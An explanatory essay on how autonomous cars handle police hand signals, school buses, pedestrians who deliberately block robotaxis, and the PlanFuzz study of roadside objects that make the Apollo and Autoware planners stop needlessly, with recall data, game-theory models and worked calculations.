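The car then has to work out which traffic the signal is for. An officer often holds back one road with a raised palm while waving on another with the other hand, and drivers on both roads see both arms. To decide which arm applies to it, the car must combine the direction of the officer's palm, body and head with a map of the lanes. Even if it correctly labels a gesture as "go", it can still make a serious mistake if the officer was signalling to the cars on its left.

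Finally, the car has to remember the command. A traffic light stays red for as long as drivers must wait, but an officer may raise a palm for two seconds and then turn away to deal with someone else. The drivers who stopped are still supposed to wait until the officer lets them go or stops controlling the intersection.

In the reported account of 26E087, the car failed at this last step. It had stopped, so it must have found the officer, recognised the gesture and treated it as a command it had to follow. But it did not keep following the command after the officer disappeared from view.

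### How long a stop command should last

Two software faults could produce this behaviour. The system may have stored the command as part of its record of the officer, and deleted that record when it stopped tracking the officer. Or it may have kept the command but given more weight to the intersection appearing clear. According to The Straits Times, Waymo says the remedy will make its cars respond better to manual commands, which is consistent with either fault.

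A driving system could easily make the mistake of deleting an officer's command along with the officer's track. The research system that Fang and López built in 2018 dropped any person it had not seen for one second. That is sensible for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, because an old position quickly becomes useless, but a command stays valid for longer. Uber's software had a related fault in Tempe, where it discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's classification.

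An example with invented numbers shows how long a car should wait. Suppose officers hold back one direction of traffic for 30 seconds on average, and the chance that they release it is the same in every second. If the car loses sight of the officer for t seconds, the probability that the command still applies is

P = e^(−t/30)

After one second, P is about 97%, and after three seconds it is about 90%. Suppose also that one premature start in ten causes a collision, and that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. By the same reasoning as the yielding rule, the car should move only when

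P × 0.1 × 1,000 < 1 − P

which means P must be below 1/101, or about 1%. That takes 138 seconds. Nobody would want a car to sit at an intersection for more than two minutes because a bus had passed in front of an officer, but it would rarely have to. A passing vehicle hides someone for a few seconds, after which the car can look for the officer again. The calculation mainly shows that a short gap in the view is almost no reason to move.

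The vehicles that hid the officer were further evidence that the command to wait was still in force. Officers usually stop one road so that vehicles on the other can go. If cross-traffic was passing in front of the robotaxi, it was probably moving because the officer had told the robotaxi to wait.

Even without the officer, the robotaxi had a reason to wait, because a large obstruction hid some of the traffic that might reach its path. The other vehicle came from behind that obstruction. When the view is blocked, detecting no vehicle is weak evidence that none is coming. As at the school in Santa Monica, a car beside a hidden area has to move slowly enough to stop for whatever may come out of it. Better memory would have kept this robotaxi in place, but it would not correct a tendency to treat an unseen area as empty.

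A car can also keep following a command for too long. Officers leave, traffic lights start working again, and sometimes another officer takes over with different signals. The car needs a way to detect that a command no longer applies even if nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. It could check whether the officer has gone, or whether the vehicles next to it have been moving for some time. Relying on the movement of other vehicles alone is risky, because the officer may have released only the neighbouring lane.

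### The school bus recall of December 2025

Waymo had already recalled its cars once for driving on while a signal still required them to wait. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop until the lights stop flashing and the sign folds back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and submitted on 10 December 2025, concerns cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on too early.

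Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the path. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. The problem began because a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

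The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus's stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company sent a software correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. With the new software, a car is supposed to stay stopped for a school bus even when it would otherwise move out of the way.

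Waymo also wrote that its cars' sensors and functions for avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but a bus can hide a child until the child is directly in front of the car. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, listing 19 illegal passes. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

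### How far the two failures are alike

In both cases the car stopped correctly and then moved before anyone had cleared it to go. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which questioned Waymo about the buses, described a car that failed to "stop and remain stopped". That description would also fit the collision in May, although the causes are different.

| | School buses, 25E084 | Hand signals, 26E087 |
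|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 4,488 |
| Signal to stop | Flashing red lights or stop arm | Officer's gesture |
| Reported reason for moving | Car calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle | Officer hidden; intersection looked clear |
| Collisions | None | One described |
| First reported event to last update | 8 weeks | 26 weeks |

Nothing in the school bus filing suggests that the cars had stopped detecting the lights or the stop arm. The planner had the signal but gave another goal more weight because of a wrong prediction about what the bus or another vehicle intended, so better memory would not have helped. At the intersection in May, the hand signal was no longer visible, and giving it the highest priority would have had no effect if the software had already deleted it. Fixing one fault could leave the other in place, which may be why the hand-signal collision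 happened six months after Waymo had corrected the school bus software.

In each case, the planner treated a stop as a choice it could keep reconsidering. This is useful with ordinary pedestrians at the kerb, but it is a weakness when the car has been commanded to stop. The car should then wait for evidence that the command has ended, even if its latest estimate of the scene favours going. For a school bus, that evidence is easy to define, because the lights go off and the arm folds back. But an officer ends the command with another brief gesture, which the car may also miss.

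The bus failure also shows that a change meant to smooth traffic can be unsafe. People complain when driverless cars block buses and fire engines, so Waymo had good reason to build a feature that moves its cars out of the way. But the feature acted on a guess about another vehicle's intention, even though the flashing lights were unambiguous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave a partly similar explanation for a recall over freeway construction zones, saying its cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

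The results of the school bus update are a reason for caution about the new one. BGR reports that the Austin school district counted at least five further violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Waymo took 12 days to update all its cars, so old software might explain one or two early cases, but it can't explain later ones. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the NTSB is investigating an illegal pass in January 2026, two months after the last update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, and according to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

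Waymo completed the hand-signal update on 6 November, but that shows only that the cars have new software. A test on a closed course would give better evidence of whether the update works. An officer could stop the car, and a van could then block the car's view of the officer for two seconds in some runs and twenty in others, with the traffic light green in half the runs. The testers would also need runs in which the officer walks away, to check that the car eventually leaves.

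### Whose signals should count?

Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Anyone on the street can control a car that obeys any raised hand, but one that obeys only people in uniform may drive past a bystander trying to keep traffic away from a crash.

In California, a driver's duty to obey someone directing traffic depends on visible signs of authority. Section 2800 of the state's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful signal from a peace officer who is in uniform and performing duties under the code. Section 21100.3 covers people appointed by a local authority to direct traffic, provided they are wearing official insignia. A passer-by has no such power, but a careful driver who saw one waving both arms before a bend would still slow down, because the driver would take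 the gesture as evidence of danger, whoever made it.

An automated car could make the same distinction. Suppose one in twenty people who wave at it from the roadside is warning of a real hazard ahead, and a tenth of those hazards would lead to a collision. The chance of a collision is then 0.5%, five times a yielding threshold of 0.1%. The car should slow down and look, but it doesn't have to wait for the person's permission to continue.

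A car should be more careful about obeying signals to go than signals to stop. If it obeys a false "stop", it usually loses time and perhaps blocks the vehicles behind it. If it obeys a false "go" at a red light, it may drive into crossing traffic. A sensible planner would therefore stop for almost anyone, but pass a red light only for someone who appears to have authority. It would also check first that the path is clear, because even a real officer can wave a car forward without having noticed a cyclist.

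The drawback of this policy is that anyone can still hold the car for a while by raising a palm. That person is exploiting the car's caution, but the car has interpreted the gesture correctly. An impostor in a convincing uniform instead presents the car with false evidence about who is giving the order. A better image classifier might reject a poor costume, but no camera can confirm that someone in a genuine-looking uniform works for the police. Human drivers can't confirm it either, so they rely on the surroundings, such as a patrol car or broken traffic lights, and on the law against impersonating an officer.

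When a scene is unclear, a driverless Waymo can also check a person's authority by consulting remote staff, who may recognise a crash or a prank on video more easily than the software can. However, the car has to detect that it needs help. In May it apparently treated the intersection as clear, so nothing would have prompted it to ask.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, requires companies operating driverless cars to keep a telephone line open for emergency services and to fit each car with a device that lets nearby responders talk to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message closing an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. If a car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket.

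A message through the company is harder to fake than a gesture, and it doesn't depend on the car's view of one officer. It suits a fire or a crash scene that will stay closed for an hour, but it is too slow to replace a raised hand. A car at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. An officer at a busy intersection may change which road goes first several times in that time, and the car still has to see and remember each change.

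## People who stop robotaxis by standing in front of them

A person can hold a robotaxi in place just by standing close in front of it, without a uniform or a raised palm. People in San Francisco have done this to harass passengers, to vandalise cars and for fun. In the cases below, the software detected the person and correctly kept the car from driving into them. People exploited the rule that the car must not move towards a person, so better predictions of whether pedestrians will cross would not have helped the passengers.

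### Blocked at a red light, September 2024

A man stood in front of the Waymo Amina Green was riding in at a red light, and a second man joined him. Green told 404 Media that the car would not move and that its screen showed a message like "We will help you shortly" (*Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*). One of the men made a "call me" gesture at her while she shouted at them to get out of the way. They came back once more and stood in front of the car for a few minutes.

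When the men left, the car still did not move. Green pressed the support button on the screen, staff asked if she was all right, and the car set off. According to The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), the support operator said staff had seen the situation through the car's cameras. Green declined an offer to call the police because the men had gone, and Waymo gave her a free ride.

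A human driver with a man in front of the car would also have had to stay put, or reverse if the road behind was clear. By the test suggested earlier, the car made no mistake in stopping. The delay after the men left is harder to defend. It looks more like a fault in how the car resumes a trip, though it is unclear from either account whether staff had to restart it.

### Six minutes in January 2026

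*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith, New York Times, March 2026) describes an attack on a Waymo taking Doug Fulop and two other people home. A man crossed the street in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. He also tried to open the locked doors, so getting out and running did not seem safe.

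The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. The software does not let riders take the wheel. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

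Griffith writes that a taxi driver would have driven away. A driver probably would have done so while the man was hitting the side windows and the road ahead was clear, but not while he stood in front of the car. Waymo's answer to the passengers covered both situations, so the policy was broader than a ban on driving at people. One reason for the extra caution is that someone pulling at a door may be holding on to the car, with his feet close to the wheels.

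The same policy led to a worse outcome in May. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson stayed where it was after one of two men grabbed its bumper. Remote staff declined his request to move it while the men smashed windows and climbed on the car. Locked doors had been enough to protect Fulop, but they were not enough once the men were breaking the glass. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Watson was in the front passenger seat as the windscreen shattered and could not sound the horn. He was trapped for about ten minutes and reported a possible cut from the glass.

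### What "rare" could mean

Waymo called cases like Green's "exceedingly rare" in 2024 and Fulop's a "rare occurrence" in 2026. It has not given a figure for either claim, and none of these news reports includes a count. The Washington Post interviewed four passengers who had been harassed or felt threatened, so Green's case was not unique, but the interviews don't show how common such cases are.

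Waymo's cars made 15 million trips in 2025, according to Griffith. If someone harassed the passengers on one trip in a million, there would have been 15 cases that year. One trip in 100,000 would mean 150 cases, or about three a week, and a company could honestly call either rate rare. News reports aren't enough to show which rate is closer to the truth, because they mostly cover passengers who filmed the incident or contacted a journalist. They also mix harassment with other problems. One of the Post's four passengers was stuck behind two drivers in a road-rage dispute that had nothing to do with her car.

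A useful count would separate cars with passengers from empty ones, and record how long each car was stuck and whether anyone tried to get in. Waymo could probably compile most of this from its support calls and camera footage.

### Why a car that always stops deters nobody

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this game to pedestrians and automated cars. Millard-Ball's summary for city planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians today usually give way even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it follows the law, so a pedestrian can step out safely as long as the car has room to brake.

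Suppose that waiting for a car to pass costs a pedestrian 1 and being hit costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the car fails to stop, stepping out has an expected cost of p × 1,000. It pays whenever

p × 1,000 < 1, so p < 1/1,000

Stepping out is therefore worthwhile for the pedestrian if the car fails to stop less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the car always stops, p is zero, so the pedestrian's expected loss is zero however severe a collision would be.

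The men in front of Green's car wanted it to stay where it was, so the calculation has to use the value of the encounter to them instead of the value of avoiding a wait. If the encounter was worth 10 to them, they would have accepted any risk below 1 in 100. The car was already stationary, so the only risk was that it would start moving with someone in front of it.

When the car is moving, a pedestrian can rely on its brakes only within a certain range of distances. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, define this range by two limits. One is the distance the car needs to stop, which follows from the same formula as in the Santa Monica example. The other is the distance it covers while the pedestrian crosses its path:

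distance covered during the crossing = v × w / u

An automated car travelling at 40 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second reaction time needs 11 metres to stop. If the car is 2 metres wide and doesn't brake, it covers 16 metres in the time a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes to cross its path. Someone who steps out when the car is between 11 and 16 metres away will therefore be hit unless it brakes, and it can still stop in time. A human driver who takes a full second to react needs 20 metres, so could not stop in time for anyone who steps out in that range. The automated car's faster reactions save lives, but they also let people force it to stop by stepping out at distances where a human driver would have hit them.

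### Could a car play chicken back?

When a machine yields to everyone and makes little or no progress, roboticists call it the freezing robot problem. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model, Sequential Chicken, of how a car might negotiate instead. A car and a pedestrian approach the same crossing point along two lines of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Slowing down loses time, but if both reach the crossing point together they crash, which the model treats as much worse for both of them.

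The value of any position depends on the four positions that could follow it. If y and x are the numbers of squares the car and the pedestrian still have to travel, the model calculates v(y, x) from

v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

The analysis works backwards from the positions where the game ends. In the solution, each player becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. Once only one of them slows down, the other keeps going and passes first. The pedestrian sometimes gives way because a small risk of a crash remains.

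A single-turn version shows the size of that risk. Suppose that a player who yields loses 1 point, whatever the other does, and that in a crash each player loses 1,000. Neither player can gain by changing strategy if each refuses to yield once in 1,000 encounters. Both then refuse at the same time once in a million encounters. If each of Waymo's 15 million trips in 2025 had included ten such encounters, the cars would have hit about 150 people. With a more realistic penalty for a crash, there would be far fewer collisions. But if a car refused to yield only once in a million encounters, people couldn't learn this from experience, so the threat would work only if they were told about it and believed it.

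Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to hit people occasionally, and they warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They suggest a milder penalty that the car applies more often. In their worked example, a penalty worth 10 would deter a calculating pedestrian if the car applied it more than one time in ten, and a penalty worth 2 would deter them if the car applied it more than half the time. The penalties they discuss include sounding the horn, spraying water and driving uncomfortably close. They note that the legal status of even these small harms is unclear.

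A horn is the easiest of these penalties to defend, since human drivers already use one. But a penalty has to be unpleasant for the person who receives it, and a man screaming at a car may enjoy the attention a horn brings. Driving uncomfortably close is a worse idea, because the car can't determine whether the person in front of it is able to step aside.

### What people do around driverless cars

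Millard-Ball based his prediction on a model, and he told UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that he had not yet tested it in person. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video study in which pedestrians seemed likely to take advantage of a cautious car once they understood it.

Their own experiments gave very different results depending on the setting. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, the model fitted their behaviour best if they treated a collision as about as bad as 3 seconds of waiting. In virtual reality, where a car could appear to hit them, the best fit made a collision almost infinitely worse than waiting. People were more careful when the danger felt real than when they knew nothing could happen to them. That is consistent with Millard-Ball's reasoning, but the laboratory participants also seem to have treated the task as a competition.

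*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* describes the first trial of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. In the trial, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle that played the game against them. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps that slowed them to roughly the same degree. An experimenter on board could stop the vehicle at once by releasing a switch. Participants' behaviour again best fit a model in which a collision was as bad as a 3-second delay.

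The experimenter made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops are few, and people don't always explain their own behaviour reliably. Still, this is the most direct experimental evidence for the mechanism in Millard-Ball's argument, because these people pushed harder when they knew someone would stop the vehicle.

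Studies closer to ordinary traffic support a weaker version of the prediction. Rothenbucher and others at Stanford University (2016) hid the driver of a car so that it looked driverless, and observed 67 people who met it. This method captures first reactions well, but the prediction is about what people do after they have learned that the car always stops. *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust and behaviour change, with 33 people at intersections without traffic signals in a commercial robotaxi zone. This design, too, can only partly test the prediction, because someone can trust a car to stop and still choose not to delay it.

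In a Coventry University-led study of 281 people, participants were more likely to cross in front of an automated car when it was travelling uphill, according to CILT UK's *Study suggests autonomous vehicles should adopt more cautious driving styles*. They also considered the weather and the car's distance. A car stops in a shorter distance uphill, so participants may have been judging whether it could stop rather than whether it would. If so, they were already relying on the car to brake.

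How much a person loses by waiting probably matters too. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) reports an augmented-reality study in which runners were much more likely than walkers to take risks. A runner who has to stop loses momentum, and in the worked example, the more someone loses by waiting, the larger the risk worth taking.

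The strongest evidence against a general takeover of the streets by pedestrians is that Waymo tripled its annual trips in 2025, which would have been impossible if most pedestrians blocked its cars whenever they could. However, most other cars on those streets still had human drivers, and a person who steps out in front of a Waymo may walk into the path of one of them. Millard-Ball described a future city in which almost every car is automated, and no study has tested that situation.

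For now, a small number of people exploit the cars on purpose. In Golden Gate Park, a few cyclists laughed as they swerved back and forth in front of a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter to delay it.

### More assertive driving

Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley in December 2025 that the company had tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A pedestrian told her that another Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front.

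Assertive driving probably helps with people who hover near the road, because a car that slows for every one of them encourages them to step out. It won't deter someone who knows the car will still brake if they step in front of it, and it is no use once the car has stopped and somebody is standing against the bumper. The attacks on Fulop's and Watson's cars both happened after Bindley's report.

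Meanwhile, cautious pedestrians give way to the bluff, sometimes even when they have the right of way, as in the crosswalk test in San Francisco. The Coventry researchers recommend that in risky conditions cars instead drive more cautiously and slow earlier to show that they will yield. Waymo could combine the two approaches by making its cars assertive with other vehicles and cautious at crosswalks, but people could still deliberately block the cars as easily as before.

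### Reversing and changing route

After the attack on Fulop, SFist, a San Francisco news site, asked whether the car should have detected the danger and driven away, even at the risk of hitting the attacker or someone else. Reversing avoids driving at a person in front, and a car with cameras on all sides can check behind it better than most drivers.

An attacker can follow a slowly reversing car on foot, and a car that reverses fast endangers anyone behind it. At a red light, another car may be right behind. Reversing might also have injured the man holding Watson's bumper. Griffith reports that five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025 and banged on its windows for about five minutes. That car could not have moved safely in any direction.

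A reasonable compromise would let a robotaxi pull away slowly when the road ahead is clear, the attacker is at the side or rear, and nobody is touching the car. This might have shortened Fulop's six minutes, but it would not have helped Green while the men stood in front of her car.

Changing the route works better before anyone blocks the car. Stephanie, one of the passengers the Post interviewed, was riding home with her sister when a car full of young men began following them and shouting. She did not want to lead them to her home but did not know how to change the car's destination. Waymo says passengers can use its app to change the destination or tell the car to pull over, or ask support staff to do it. Staff cannot choose the specific route. A clearly marked button that sends the car to a busy, well-lit place would have suited her situation and would not require changing how the car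 behaves around people.

If people block robotaxis to keep them off a street, rerouting every blocked car and having it avoid the street afterwards gives those people what they want. Passengers may still prefer the detour to sitting still.

### Remote help

Waymo's remote operators can give a stuck car simple prompts, for instance at a broken traffic light. Gazetteer's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* cites safety researcher Philip Koopman as saying that, in Waymo's view, these operators do not drive the cars in the usual sense and are not there to deal with threats to riders. Waymo can send a human driver for serious problems, but the driver would probably arrive after a six-minute attack had ended. If the attack were still going on, the driver would have to walk up to the attacker to reach the wheel.

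Letting remote staff drive would give them more options, but it would create a new danger. Senator Ed Markey warned, in remarks quoted by Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026), that hostile actors could physically take over a remote-assistance centre abroad and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Delay is also a problem. If a remotely driven car takes half a second to respond to an event on the street, it travels 1.4 metres in that time even at 10 km/h, which is too far when someone is standing beside it.

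A remote operator would also face the same moral and legal limits as the software, and deciding whether to drive at a person would be no easier for someone watching on a screen. Koopman told the Post that passengers cannot command a car to break the rules of the road, for example by driving at a person in self-defence.

Staff can also call the police, stay on the line and speak to the attacker through a loudspeaker, all without moving the car. The Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* suggests that kind of public shaming, or a loud alarm, as part of a wider effort to make blocking a robotaxi socially unacceptable. This may work on pranksters who would be embarrassed. In Fulop's case, bystanders cheered for the attacker, so more attention might have encouraged him, although their cheering eventually drew him away from the car.

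### Camera evidence and prosecution

A robotaxi's cameras are likely to get close-range footage of anyone who blocks it, so offenders should be easier to punish than in most cases of street harassment. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in the Los Angeles car, said the recording reassured him. Barmann reports that San Francisco police arrested Walker Reed Quinn in summer 2025 and that prosecutors charged him with felony vandalism after four documented incidents involving Waymo cars.

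By the same arithmetic as before, a fine 200 times as bad as waiting would deter pedestrians who weigh the odds if authorities punished more than one offender in 200. Unlike the threat of a collision, a fine would deter people without injuring anyone. But someone in a rage is unlikely to weigh the odds, and punishment weeks later doesn't help the passengers who were trapped.

Enforcement against minor blocking would also be unpopular. Changing Lanes considers automatic fines based on facial recognition and concludes that no Western city would accept the surveillance. The essay also notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. A person who steps out just to make a car brake may therefore face no penalty. A rule strict enough to catch them could also punish people who misjudged a gap or were slow to cross.

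Violent attacks are a clearer case for prosecution, but the best evidence, the car's footage, doesn't always reach the police. Waymo refused to give Stephanie the video that might have shown her pursuers' licence plate, and it refused Watson's request too. It says it responds to lawful requests from investigators and takes legal action when appropriate. Watson had feared for his life, but according to Barmann, San Francisco police classed the attack on his car as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the car's owner, wanted to press charges. Waymo could remove this obstacle without changing its software, by pressing charges whenever someone attacks a car with a passenger inside.

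## Roadside objects that make a cautious planner stop

An automated car can also stop when nobody is in its way. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) put two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane in a driving simulator. The car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later.

"Too Afraid to Drive" is described in its own text as the first systematic search for semantic denial of service in planners. Its search program, PlanFuzz, tested planners from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. These planners followed rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. PlanFuzz gave them the correct type, size and position of every object, so detection errors could not cause a stop.

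### Telling an overcautious stop from a justified one

The study assumes an attacker who can't tamper with the car's software or spoof its sensors, and can only add ordinary things to the street, such as a dumped box, a parked bicycle, a vehicle or a pedestrian. Putting a box in the middle of the lane doesn't count as an attack on the planner, because the car should stop for it.

The same stops can happen without an attacker. Wan and colleagues cite a passenger's video in which a Waymo car got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car called remote staff twice, which made things worse, and a roadside crew eventually came. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, but they found no official explanation.

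A test program can easily detect a collision, but a needless stop looks just like a necessary one in the car's records. PlanFuzz therefore uses planning invariants, rules that define when the car ought to keep going. Each invariant names a driving situation, sets conditions for the objects nearby and gives the behaviour that the planner should keep to as long as every object meets its condition. On a single-lane road, the conditions are roughly these:

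- a static object lies completely outside the lane;
- another vehicle stays behind the car or in its own lane;
- a pedestrian is off the road and is either standing still or not moving towards the lane.

If all of these hold and the car stops anyway, PlanFuzz records a fault. Wan and colleagues based the conditions on common driving norms, including those in California's driver handbook. Their eight invariants cover single-lane and multi-lane roads, lane changes, driving around an obstruction, three kinds of intersection, and parking.

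The invariants are convincing for boxes but less so for people. A pedestrian who stands still beside the road meets the condition but may be about to cross, and the pose experiments described earlier found that a standing person's pose gives almost no warning of the first step. PlanFuzz can therefore count a stop as overcautious when a careful driver would also have stopped.

### How Apollo declares an empty lane blocked

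One of the faults comes from a few lines of Apollo's code that check whether the car fits through a lane. The planner starts with the lane's full width, adds a 0.4 m safety buffer to any static object at the sides, and subtracts any part of the lane that the buffers cover. It then compares the remaining width with the car's width, which Apollo sets at 2.11 m.

Suppose a lane is 2.7 m wide, which Wan and colleagues give as the minimum for American urban roads, and a box stands just outside each edge. The planner calculates

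2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 m

This is less than 2.11 m, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. On a road with only one lane, the car stops and doesn't move again. But the boxes are not in the lane, and the car would fit between them with about 30 cm to spare on each side. Most human drivers would slow down and go through.

The fault appears only on narrow roads. With boxes at both edges, Apollo needs a lane at least 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 m wide, so it would drive through a 3.5 m lane. Autoware has a similar rule with a much larger buffer of 1.2 m. Wan and colleagues calculate that objects beside the lane can stop Autoware on single-lane roads up to 4.35 m wide. In a 2.7 m lane, boxes more than 80 cm outside the lane on each side can still stop the car.

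### Searching for a decision that is about to change

PlanFuzz looks for such faults by trial and selection. It takes 40 simulator recordings of normal driving and uses each planning decision in them as a starting point. (The paper gives two totals for these starting points, 11,912 and 28,789.) It adds objects at random and moves any that violate the invariant to a permitted place, for example by pushing a box that overlaps the lane off the road. It then runs the planner, keeps the arrangements that came closest to causing a stop, varies them and repeats.

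The planner's output alone can't show which arrangements came close, because it is "drive" until the moment it becomes "stop". PlanFuzz therefore looks at the numbers that the code compares. In the 2.7 m lane, the comparison that matters is between the free width and 2.11 m:

| Objects beside the lane | Free width | Margin above 2.11 m | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 m | 0.59 m | Drive |
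| One, at the edge | 2.3 m | 0.19 m | Drive |
| Two, at both edges | 1.9 m | −0.21 m | Stop |

The first box doesn't change the decision, but it reduces the margin by two thirds, so PlanFuzz keeps that arrangement and varies it further. A real planner makes many such comparisons. For each one that leads directly to a stop, PlanFuzz calculates

distance = k × (share of runs through the comparison that led away from a stop) × (smallest margin now / largest margin so far)

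where k is the number of steps in the code between the comparison and the decision to stop. It adds up these distances, giving less weight to comparisons that affect the decision only indirectly, and prefers arrangements with a low total.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each fault. It took 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 seconds without the step that moves objects to permitted places. A general-purpose testing tool with neither feature found none of the faults in 24 hours.

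### Nine faults in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo (3.0 and 5.0) and one of Autoware, and found nine faults. Both versions of Apollo had the same seven, all of which were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

| Planner | Situation | What triggers the fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
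| Apollo | Changing lanes | Vehicle following behind | Car never changes lane |
| Apollo | Driving around an obstruction | Second object in front of the first | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Driving around an obstruction | Objects beside the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
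| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

Wan and colleagues count seven permanent stops, but one of these is the pedestrian leaving the intersection, which their table lists only as a possible permanent stop. They checked every fault by hand and found no false positives, meaning that each stop violated an invariant. The result therefore depends on the invariants being sound. The study also can't show how often such stops happen on real streets, because PlanFuzz searches for arrangements that cause them.

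Wan and colleagues classify five of the nine faults as errors in judging what another road user intends. At a stop sign, for instance, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits until they have gone. It includes bicycles up to 5 metres from a lane, even if they are stationary and riderless. A human driver can tell that a bicycle without a rider is not waiting for its turn. When an object stands in front of a parked truck, Apollo treats the truck as queuing in traffic and waits for it to move.

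For a standing pedestrian, Apollo measures the shortest distance between the person and the car's planned path across the crosswalk. If that distance is below a fixed limit, the car stops. The limit is large enough to include people standing off the road, so the car waits as long as the person stays there.

The first few seconds of that wait are reasonable under the yielding rule described earlier, but the balance changes as the wait gets longer. Suppose that a needless stop of five seconds costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. If refusing to move means waiting another 30 minutes, the cost of waiting is 360, and the car should yield only if the probability of a crossing is above

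360 / (360 + 1,000) ≈ 26%

The main fault is that Apollo has no way to revise its decision to stop. A person who hasn't moved for a minute is probably not about to cross, so the car could go ahead slowly while tracking them.

For a moving pedestrian, Apollo checks whether the person is close enough to the planned path and is moving towards the car. The second check uses the person's velocity v and the line r from the person to the car:

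v · r = v_x × r_x + v_y × r_y

If the result is positive, the distance between the pedestrian and the car is shrinking, so Apollo stops. Suppose a woman has finished crossing and is walking along the pavement towards the car at 1.4 metres per second. She is 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, which we assume is within Apollo's sideways limit. Then v is (−1.4, 0), r is (−20, −4), and the result is 28. Apollo therefore yields, although she will pass 4 metres to the side of the car. The rule doesn't distinguish approaching the car from entering its path. Predicting her path by extending her line of movement would avoid this error.

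### Testing the faults with a complete driving system

The rest of the driving system might correct a wrong decision by the planner, so Wan and colleagues ran three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving software, including perception and control, more than ten times each. They did not include either of the pedestrian cases in these tests.

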